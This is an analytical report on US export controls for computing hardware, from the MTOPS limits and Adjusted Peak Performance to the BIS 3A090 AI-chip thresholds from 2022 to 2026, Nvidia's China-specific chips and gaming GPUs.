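GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) disputes the evidence for this. The Stanford study had not calculated the cost of enforcement, and its estimate of how many units are hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study had found 4,000 uncontrollable. The government had also not assessed what China or Russia would do with faster machines. GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers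 above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions, because American companies dominated the market and Japan and Germany had similar controls. The Commerce Department replied that "foreign availability" was an outdated Cold War test, and that the test should be how widely the machines had spread worldwide.

GAO's export figures suggest that the Stanford forecast was too early. About 85% of the high-performance computers that American firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997 rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, so machines rated at 7,000 were not yet common. But the desktops of 2004 show that the forecast had the direction right, and keeping the threshold at 7,000 would have gained the government a few years at most.

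In their 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer set out three premises that must hold for controls to be effective. Some problems of great importance to national security must require high-performance computing, some countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to pursue them, and the computers must have features that allow effective control. The researchers concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", because they could find few applications that strongly met all three premises.

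The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS was the hardest to defend. The President's report to Congress listed ten companies that would soon make 32-processor Itanium servers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that only Unisys was doing so by May of that year, and that the prediction had come from industry. The Commerce Department received only 16 applications in 2001 to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, so the old limit placed little burden on manufacturers. Other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

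The State Department accepted that the President's report had gaps but held that clustering had made the computers uncontrollable anyway. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. GAO agreed with Defense on this point, and argued that the new limit would let countries buy ready-made what they had struggled to build. But in 2000 GAO had found that clusters made the controls ineffective. The two positions are consistent if clusters could supply the raw speed but required much more labour, in which case the controls could hinder a weapons programme but no longer stop it.

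In November 1997 Congress passed a defence law that required the President to justify each new limit and wrote MTOPS into the statute. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the law obliged him to keep them. The Commerce Department still said in 2002 that it could not replace MTOPS without new legislation.

### Finding the machines after they were sold

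The United States also had trouble keeping track of what it had sold. Exporters had to record the final user of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but some companies listed the reseller instead, and one did not know who its resellers' customers were. American-made machines turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, 17 of them sent there illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute through a Hong Kong distributor and went back to the United States in 1997.

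The 1997 law told the Commerce Department to check every such computer in a tier 3 country after delivery. China allowed no checks before 1998 and afterwards set the schedule itself, and by January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding. The backlog included computers no longer fast enough to need a licence, so inspectors were spending time on old machines. A visit could only confirm that the computer was where it should be. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that users could easily hide what a computer was doing, and that finding out would take an intrusive and expensive search by experts.

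### What GAO's experts suggested instead

For its 2000 report, GAO collected twelve ideas from officials, laboratories and manufacturers but did not test whether any would work. The table lists those most relevant to chips, with the objections GAO heard.

| Idea | Objection |
|---|---|
| Count a computer's processors | Experts do not agree on what a processor is |
| Use a standard speed test | The result changes with the operating system, and designers can work around any one test |
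| Rate each computer at the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to | The owner can still link it to others |
| Raise the limit to what clusters can reach | Critics doubted that anyone could set such a level consistently |
| Tag computers and monitor them from afar | The user must cooperate, could tamper with the tag, and can hide what the computer is for |
| Control networking equipment | Manufacturers around the world sell it cheaply |

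Controlling networking equipment would have limited clusters directly, but the officials thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Manufacturers thought such controls might work only for high-end equipment, which was proprietary and for which buyers needed the vendor's support.

A Defense Department programme was also considering a test of memory bandwidth, the rate at which processors could read main memory. The test would have identified the traditional supercomputers from Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which moved data much faster than commodity machines and could solve some military problems that clusters could not. Industry experts estimated the market for these machines at about 300 a year. GAO reported the idea but did not assess it because the Defense Department was still reviewing it.

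### Adjusted Peak Performance

The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure rated cheap machines full of ordinary microprocessors as highly as vector supercomputers, which mattered far more to national security. One reason was that MTOPS gave credit for calculations on short numbers. Makers of ordinary processors had added instructions for sound and video that worked on short numbers, and these could up to double a computer's score, even though scientific work needs long numbers.

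Manufacturers and officials on an advisory committee devised the new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the Wassenaar countries adopted it in December 2005:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is each processor's peak rate on numbers of 64 bits or longer, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, because vector machines came much closer to their theoretical speed in tests. BIS calls the 0.3 a rough approximation. Exporters needed a licence to send computers above 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) to tier 3 countries.

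The weights discounted ordinary processors, and a rule about networks lowered the counted performance of clusters even further. Exporters had to add up the performance of all the processors in a computer if a specially designed network joined them. If the links were industry-standard, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, exporters counted only the fastest single computer in the group.

BIS's guide works through an example with AMD's Opteron, a common server processor. One Opteron runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completes two 64-bit operations per cycle, which gives it a peak rate of 0.0052 trillion operations a second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. A server with four of these processors rates 0.00624 WT, and an Ethernet cluster of such servers has the same rating however many it contains. The Cray XT3 connected Opterons of the same speed with Cray's own network, so its rating grew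 with every processor.

| Machine | Processors | Peak speed (trillion 64-bit operations per second) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cluster of 256 Opteron servers | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 1.597 |
| NEC SX-8 (vector processors) | 512 | 8.2 | 7.373 |

The first two machines have the same peak speed, but the Cray's rating is 256 times as high and more than double the limit. The NEC machine is about one and a half times as fast as the Cray, and its rating is nearly five times as high. APP worked well for telling a Cray from a room full of servers, but it did so by leaving clusters out. BIS acknowledged that the 0.75 WT limit took account of Chinese clusters already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

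APP remained in use after the debate that produced it. Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, and the United States followed in 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The 2006 guide described a possible future server with a specialised chip of 64 floating-point engines attached to an ordinary processor, and compared it to the old maths coprocessor. AI servers now look much like that, but their speed comes mostly from arithmetic on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A chip that does only such arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is. Excluding short numbers made sense in 2006, because counting them made office computers look comparable to weapons-laboratory machines, but the controls on AI chips have had to count them again.

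### What is different about AI chips

Buyers got round the MTOPS limits by using widely available parts. American dominance of the industry did little to prevent this, since the high-performance computers India built in the 1990s ran on American microprocessors of the kind used in personal computers. In January 2003 the US government stopped requiring licences for general-purpose microprocessors, except for sales to a few countries and to military users in places such as China and Russia.

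The chips behind frontier AI are not yet commodity parts, since few factories can make them and office computers contain nothing close to an H100. This concentrated production is more useful to a regulator than the American lead of the 1990s was, because the scarce item is now the chip itself rather than the machine built around it.

The Defense Department considered using memory bandwidth as a test in 2000. High-bandwidth memory now makes that test at least as clear for separating AI chips from ordinary server processors. Fast links also matter more than they did then. Many scientific problems divide into parts that exchange little data, and cheap Ethernet was good enough for them. Large training runs exchange much more, so buyers who join weaker chips over ordinary networks lose more performance. How much more is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart assume a 30% penalty for splitting a run between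 sites, which is smaller than the loss cluster builders accepted in 2000, when they reached about a third of the performance of the best machines.

In other ways AI chips are harder to control than a Cray was. The Stanford researchers thought that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, and AI developers buy chips by the tens of thousands. Each chip is small enough to carry by hand, and data centres will have old ones to sell when they replace them. In size and sales volume, AI chips resemble the workstations of 1995, which the researchers expected could no longer be controlled effectively within about two years of going on sale.

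## How US rules have defined an AI chip since 2022

In its October 2022 rules for AI, BIS created the entry 3A090, which rates single chips, whereas the supercomputer controls of the 1990s rated whole machines. BIS has since changed the test for sales to China three times, in October 2023, April 2025 and January 2026. Nvidia designed chips to fall just outside the first two versions, so 3A090 is a good case for judging how well a numerical definition works when the largest seller wants to obey the law and keep its customers.

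### October 2022: arithmetic and links

Under the first version, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two criteria. One was a score of at least 4,800 for arithmetic speed multiplied by bit length, an early form of total processing performance (TPP). The other was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting all inputs and outputs in both directions. The rule in the Federal Register excluded traffic to volatile memory, which includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a chip's memory speed made no difference.

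Both limits closely fit the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU from 2020 until the H100 replaced it. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% over the limit. Its links to other GPUs carry 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. In August 2022 the government had already told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell China the A100, the H100 and any later chip that roughly matched the A100 in both arithmetic and link speed.

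The entry applies to integrated circuits of any kind. Its examples include GPUs, Google's tensor processing units, vision processors, reprogrammable chips and custom chips. The 2022 version also had a method for scoring circuits that compute with analogue signals or light, which hardly anyone was selling. CPUs are not among the examples, although BIS named them in a looser entry that starts at 8 trillion operations a second. The list is only illustrative, so a CPU that met the criteria would also need a licence.

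BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced chips in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. In a public briefing, BIS (2022) also said that export controls would no longer aim to keep a "relative" advantage but to secure "as large of a lead as possible". A policy of relative advantage implies a threshold that rises as technology improves, as the MTOPS limits did. BIS has instead kept its threshold at 4,800 since then, so each new generation of chips has moved further above it.

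### The A800 and the H800

In November 2022, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's links cut from 900 to 400. Nvidia had to go that low because the rule also counted the connection to the server, which added 64 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 128 for the H800. The totals were 464 and 528, both under the limit of 600.

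Nvidia left the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic untouched on both chips. The H800 scored 15,832, the same as the H100 and more than three times the limit, but the rule covered only chips that met every criterion. The slower links hindered large training runs but didn't prevent them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in roughly eight weeks, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. V3 was among the best openly available models at the time.

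Exporters also complained that they could not reliably calculate the score. The rule counted "operations" without defining the term, and it included operations that only rearrange bits. One commenter pointed out that this could cover any kind of data processing and asked how to classify parts for network routers. BIS replied that it had never meant to control telecommunications equipment.

The bit length was ambiguous too. The 2022 text defined it as the length of the longest input or output of an operation, but AI chips typically multiply 8-bit numbers and add the products to a 32-bit running total. Read literally, the rule could have counted the A100's 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second as 32-bit, for a score of nearly 20,000. BIS plainly did not intend this, because its worked example treated 8-bit operations as 8-bit.

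### October 2023: TPP and performance density

BIS replaced the test a year later. BIS (2023) explained that chips outside the first definition could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new version dropped the link criterion, so the A800 and H800 needed licences on their arithmetic alone. (In its reply to one commenter BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the new text of 3A090 has none.)

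The 2023 version also specified how to count operations. Only multiply-accumulate steps count, each as two operations, and the bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. BIS had considered publishing a practitioner's guide, as it did for Adjusted Peak Performance in 2006, but simplified the text instead. The simplification removed the clause on analogue circuits, and the entry now refers only to chips with "digital processing units".

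The thresholds for data-centre chips combine TPP with performance density.

| TPP | Performance density | Rule for China from October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Sale allowed after notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Sale allowed after notice to BIS |
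| Anything lower | | No restriction under 3A090 |

The third and fourth rows show a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment, and the government has 25 days to object. The exception excludes military buyers. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year. It said a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use these chips to train large AI systems. BIS later moved the permission for exports to countries that need no notice into a separate exception, according to *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

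If a designer split an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each chip's area would shrink by the same factor as its speed, so its density would stay at 19.4 and it would still need a licence. Ten equal chips would avoid the restrictions, because each would have a TPP of 1,583 and nothing below 1,600 is restricted. A buyer would then need ten times as many chips, each with its own packaging, memory and network connection, to get the same total speed.

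Chips below a TPP of 4,800 are exempt if their maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres. BIS wanted to avoid restricting more and more consumer products, mainly gaming cards, as ordinary chips became faster.

### What counts as one chip

Many designers now build a large processor from several small pieces of silicon, called chiplets, inside one package. AMD's MI325X, a data-centre GPU, spreads its arithmetic across eight of them. Each has a TPP of about 2,600, so none would reach the 4,800 threshold alone. But the rule adds up the TPP of all the processing units on an integrated circuit, so the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900.

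The rule also adds up the TPP of separate chips on one circuit board but, according to CSET, not of chips on different boards. Server makers put eight H20s, a later Nvidia chip for China, in a single machine, each on its own board. Their combined TPP was about 18,900, but the rule still treated them as eight separate chips with a TPP of 2,368 each.

Designers could also lower a chip's density under the formula by increasing its area. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's account of BIS guidance, explains that chiplets made with older, flat transistors don't count toward that area. Otherwise a designer could have halved the density by adding a big, cheap piece of old-generation silicon.

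For chips that stack layers of logic, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) directs exporters to add up the areas of all the layers. Designers can therefore still lower the density, but only by adding expensive silicon.

Putting a restricted chip inside a larger product does not normally exempt it from the controls either. Computers that contain one need a licence under a companion entry, 4A090, and in 2023 BIS added paragraphs to nine other entries to cover products such as encryption equipment that contain one. One commenter objected that a civilian computer with a single restricted chip would need a licence. BIS refused to change this because buyers could otherwise import chips inside computers. In June 2026 BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) repeated that the controls cover both the chips and products containing them.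 There are marginal exceptions, such as DNA sequencers, which fall outside 4A090 because BIS does not class them as computers.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia designed the H20 for the 2023 thresholds and began selling it to Chinese customers in 2024. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 15% of the H100's rate. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, just below the band that starts at 2,400. Its logic die is the same size as the H100's, at 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, under the limit of 3.2 that applies to chips of that speed. At the same speed, any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have crossed that limit and required notice.

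Nvidia kept the H100's 900-gigabyte links, which the export test no longer counted, and gave the H20 faster memory (4.0 terabytes a second, against the H100's 3.35). For each pass of the model described earlier, with 70 billion 8-bit weights, the H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights from memory and the H20 takes 17.5. With one user, the H20's arithmetic adds half a millisecond or less, so having 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100 hardly matters. With many users sharing each pass, arithmetic would become the bottleneck at around 37 users on the H20 and around 300 on the H100 (ignoring prompts and the users' own working memory, which also take time). The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training but a strong one for running models.

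BIS extended 3A090 while the H20 was on sale. In December 2024 it added a paragraph for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. That made it harder for Chinese firms to buy memory for their own chips, but did not stop sales of the H20, which came with its memory already in the package. In January 2025 BIS added a note to 3A090 for chips that contract manufacturers make (BIS, 2025).

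In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government imposed a similar requirement on AMD's MI308. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. That summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

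The new criteria were sensible because they covered what the 2023 test had left out. But BIS set them in letters to companies rather than in the control list. As a result, 3A090 still did not include the H20, and other designers could not find the threshold in the regulations. A letter also binds only the firm that receives it.

### January 2026: a second line, and tests of the chips

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers a much faster chip, the H200, which is an H100 with newer and faster memory. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials decide on licences without changing the text of 3A090. Applications to sell China a chip with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second now get a case-by-case review. BIS still presumes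 that it will refuse applications for chips above either limit.

The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, which is about three-quarters of the 21,000 limit. Its memory reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, also about three-quarters of the limit for memory. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900, within half a per cent of the limit, and its memory reads 6,000 gigabytes a second. The 21,000 limit seems to have been chosen to fit the MI325X, much as the earlier performance limit of 4,800 fitted the A100, although the A100 was just above its limit and the MI325X is just below. Nvidia's next-generation B200 is well above the new limit, with a TPP of around 36,000, and its memory reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

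BIS defined memory bandwidth to cover all traffic between the processor and its working memory, whether that memory is HBM inside the package or ordinary graphics memory outside it. Traffic routed through the chip's external links must count as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, so a designer cannot avoid counting it by renaming a connection. Exporters must also report link bandwidth again, though the rule sets no limit on it.

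The largest change to classification is that an independent laboratory must now measure the chips. Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, a chip's speed was the highest figure its manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Under the January 2026 rule, the laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States and confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and in-package memory do not exceed the figures in the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory at any time.

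The laboratory may test a representative sample that it picks from each batch. That is enough to expose a false data sheet or a batch of the wrong model, but it would often miss a few faster chips hidden among slower ones. If ten chips in a batch of 1,000 were the wrong kind, a random sample of 20 would include at least one only about 18% of the time. The test also applies only when the exporter already accepts that the chip needs a licence and wants the easier review. Nobody has to measure a chip whose data sheet puts it below the thresholds in 3A090.

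The conditions on supply may do more to end the practice of making special versions for China. According to the rule's summary, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must also show that the total TPP of that model shipped to China is no more than half of that shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China, like the H800 or the H20, has no American sales and therefore a quota of zero. Nvidia could not expect a case-by-case review for a new chip designed for the Chinese market with a TPP of 20,999.

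BIS gave different reasons than it had in 2022. It wrote that the change would secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions would keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. This is closer to the "relative" advantage that BIS had given up in 2022.

### Seven chips against the criteria

The figures below are the makers' specifications or follow from them.

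| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other GPUs (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | Irrelevant above 4,800 TPP | about 900 | 6,000 |

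The next table applies each published test to all seven, including chips that came out after BIS had replaced it.

| Chip | October 2022 test | October 2023 test | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Below both |
| A800, H800 | Outside | Licence needed | Below both, but made for China |
| H20 | Outside | Outside | Below both, but made for China |
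| H200, MI325X | Licence needed | Licence needed | Below both |

The 2023 test covered the chips that prompted it but not the later H20. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, lists no change to the chip thresholds. The rule instead sets a limit for whole data centres.

### Whether the definition has failed

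One can read this history as a definition that keeps failing. BIS chose a measure, Nvidia reduced only that measure, and BIS noticed after many chips had reached China. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 for about a year before the 2023 rule, and the H20 for more than a year before the letter. New rules did not recover chips already sold. DeepSeek announced V3 more than a year after BIS had closed the gap that let it buy H800s.

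BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter argued that only a small group of specialists could understand it, so smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse legal sales. Others warned that the controls were helping Chinese suppliers. BIS disputed the first point but agreed to simplify the text. On the second, it accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill the gaps but said it had targeted items China could not yet make.

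The other reading is that BIS maintained the definition as a tax authority maintains a tax code, with each revision closing the gap that the last product had used. Chips designed to stay just under the limits had to give up more performance each time. The A800 lost a third of its link speed and the H800 more than half, but both kept their full arithmetic speed for AI. The H20 lost 85% of that arithmetic speed. A chip that stayed under the limits in all the criteria used since 2022 would need cuts to arithmetic speed, link speed and memory bandwidth together, which would make it poor for both training and running models.

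The second reading seems to me nearer the truth as far as classification goes.

Anyone with a data sheet could calculate which side of the control threshold an A800 or an H20 fell on. The MTOPS limits rose because ordinary computers had caught up with them and officials could no longer maintain them. In January 2026 BIS allowed exports of the H200 because government policy had changed, though it could still easily tell the H200 from a B200.

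BIS misjudged which properties mattered. It treated links between chips as essential in 2022 but dropped them from its definition in 2023, and it ignored memory bandwidth until 2025, when running models had already become a much larger share of AI computing. A regulator that has to guess the next important property will usually be late, and the delay here seems typically to be about a year.

The published text of 3A090 still does not restrict a chip with a TPP just under 1,600, whatever its density and even if it has very fast links and HBM. Anyone using such chips in bulk would depend on the links between them, and in 2023 BIS asked for ideas on limiting links between chips. It invited proposals for chips that could work together in groups of up to 256, but whose hardware would limit traffic outside the group to one gigabyte a second. BIS suggested exempting such chips from 3A090 because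 they could train small and medium-sized models but not the largest. No later revision contains the exemption.

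## Gaming graphics cards that can run AI

Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, does about 40% as much AI arithmetic per second as an H100, and shops sell it to the public. BIS decided in 2023 to regulate such cards more lightly than data-centre chips.

### The circuits gaming cards share with data-centre chips

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card from 2022 until early 2025, has 512 matrix units, and the H100 has 528. Each H100 unit completes 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, four times as many as a 4090 unit, but the 4090 runs at a higher clock speed, so the H100 is three times as fast overall.

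| Product | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Fastest connection to other GPUs (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 |
| RTX Pro 6000 (workstation) | about 8,000 | 96 | 1,792 | 128 |
| H100 (data centre) | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |

The memory figures for the 5090 come from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Upgrades RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell GPU With Monstrous 72GB VRAM*. For the Pro 6000, Nvidia advertises 4,000 trillion AI operations a second. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and is doubled by assuming the chip can skip zeros, so the TPP is 4,000 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8,000.

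Gaming cards use graphics memory, which is cheaper than HBM but holds less. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples needs three 5090s, but splitting it across them is not hard. Each card holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. For a model of this size, those results are roughly 8,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, for each word or part of a word, which is trivial for any connection.

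In training, by contrast, cards that work on different pieces of text must regularly combine the corrections each has calculated for the weights. One set of corrections for 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, is 140 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 2.2 seconds through the 5090's slot and 0.3 seconds over the H100's links.

The remaining differences are practical. A 4090 takes up more than three slots and its fans blow hot air into the case, so few fit in a server. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers, the software that lets a computer control the card, forbids use in data centres. Gaming cards in data centres also get little support or warranty cover. Engineers could probably deal with all of this with enough effort, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The cards would still have slower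 arithmetic and slower memory.

### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

BIS and companies' lawyers judge whether a chip belongs to the data-centre group from its features and its maker's marketing. According to CSET, a product outside the group never needs an ordinary licence. A seller to China must notify BIS and wait before shipping a product with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but can ship one with a lower TPP without notice. CSET gives the example of the RTX 4090, which requires this notice when sold to China but not when sold to a Vietnamese subsidiary of Baidu, the Chinese internet company.

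The 4090 was outside the October 2022 controls because it had no fast links. When BIS dropped the link criterion a year later, the card was 10% above the line:

512 matrix units × 256 operations per cycle × 2.52 billion cycles a second = 330 trillion operations a second

330 trillion × 16 bits gives a TPP of about 5,285

Nvidia then made the RTX 4090 D for China. It has 456 matrix units and the same clock speed and memory as the original, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*. The same calculation gives a TPP of about 4,707, 2% below the threshold. Chinese customers could therefore buy a gaming card with twice the arithmetic speed and a quarter of the memory bandwidth of the H20, the best data-centre chip Nvidia could then sell them.

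For the next generation, Nvidia kept all the cores but cut the advertised AI speed by 29%, which put the RTX 5090 D at about 4,750. The US government then blocked the card based on its memory bandwidth. The April 2025 letter that restricted the H20 also covered chips with similar memory bandwidth, and TechNode's *NVIDIA's special edition RTX 5090 DD for China to launch in August* (2025) reported that new US restrictions had barred the 5090 D. The card's bandwidth is 1,792 gigabytes a second, less than half the H20's, so the limit must be well below the H20's bandwidth. The replacement Nvidia launched that August has 24 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes a second.

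### How many cards China could collect

IAPS simulated three scenarios up to 2035 to see what would happen if Chinese buyers tried to collect as many high-end gaming cards as they could.

| Scenario | What the buyers do | How IAPS rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Import legally, at a scale that avoids provoking tighter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and policy on gaming cards stays the same |
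| Massive investment | Spend heavily on legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would react; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Import less legally and have to smuggle some | The result of better policy |

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better enforcement would cut the number by roughly a factor of three. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs, and IAPS estimated that they offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But it also estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. The whole stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as AI chips made in China.

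That would still be enough to quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A rough calculation supports this. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which 100,000 RTX 4090s running at only a fifth of their peak speed would finish in about 35 days. IAPS did not expect a developer with such a stockpile to keep pace with the leading developers.

The speed gap has grown faster than IAPS expected, at least in rated specifications. The H100 has three times the TPP of the 4090, in line with the estimate for 2025. But Nvidia's B200, which was shipping in quantity by 2025, has more than five times the TPP of the 5090 and about four and a half times its memory bandwidth.

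### Reconditioned cards and the RTX Pro 5500

IAPS cited news reports of Chinese workshops that rebuilt gaming cards with more memory or in shapes that fit servers. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review outlet, found independent repair shops that salvaged parts from dead boards of banned GPUs and modified them by hand. Chinese sellers offer 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, double the original amount. Two of these can hold the 70-gigabyte model that would barely fit on three ordinary 4090s. The extra memory doesn't change the card's TPP, and it is added after the card has reached China. Moving a processor to another board also causes problems for any record that tracks the board's serial number.

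In 2026 the larger trade was in a legal product. That September, Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card for professionals who do design or simulation. It has as many cores as the 5090 and 84 gigabytes of memory, according to Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*. Its memory bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes a second. This and the replacement for the 5090 D suggest that Nvidia is designing for a limit of 1,400.

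China's industry ministry soon asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies for their purchasing plans, after earlier Chinese curbs on imports (The News International 2026, *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*). In October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together ordered more than 3 million of the cards, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). Weimob, a much smaller marketing software company, plans a cluster of about 5,000, partly to rent out.

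The Pro 5500's legal position depends on its arithmetic speed. If its matrix units run as fast as the 5090's, its TPP is about 6,700, and it can go to China under the notice procedure only because Nvidia sells it as a workstation card. If Nvidia has slowed them, as it did in the 5090 D, the card's TPP may be under 4,800, and it would then need no notice. Weimob's cluster would match the arithmetic speed of about 2,100 H100s in the first case and at most 1,500 in the second.

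The three million cards ordered in one month match the number IAPS thought a determined stockpiler might collect in years, but Nvidia may deliver far fewer. Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reported warnings that Nvidia could fill only about 10% of the orders, or some 300,000 cards. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* relayed a lower estimate, or about 60,000 cards at October's average price of $11,700.

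Press reports in 2025 said that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C in 2026, each with a TPP of roughly 12,800. Adding 60,000 Pro 5500s would increase the total TPP of those chips by about 5%, and adding 300,000 would increase it by up to a quarter. The full 3 million would supply about twice as much TPP as Huawei's chips, or more. So the estimate of a fifth or less looks about right for what Chinese companies are likely to receive, but that is because Nvidia's supply is limited, as US rules would have allowed far more.

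The price advantage has gone, too. The 5090 launched at $1,999, and a shop listed the Pro 5500, which has the same processor configuration, at $17,999, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. Even at October's average price, the Chinese buyers were paying about as much per unit of arithmetic as for a $30,000 H100. They are paying for the memory and for a card they can legally import.

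### Nvidia's attempt to keep miners away

Nvidia once tried to separate gamers from cryptocurrency miners with firmware, the software stored on the card. In early 2021 Ethereum miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. Ethereum's calculation depended on fast memory, so GPUs remained competitive for it long after Bitcoin miners had moved to specialised chips. That February Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with drivers and firmware that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. It also launched separate mining cards with no video outputs. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards.

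Nvidia's limit on mining speed failed. Some owners were mining at full speed on the RTX 3060 within weeks, and by May 2022 mining software could reach full speed on the limited cards generally. Ethereum stopped using miners that September, so Nvidia did not need to try another limit.

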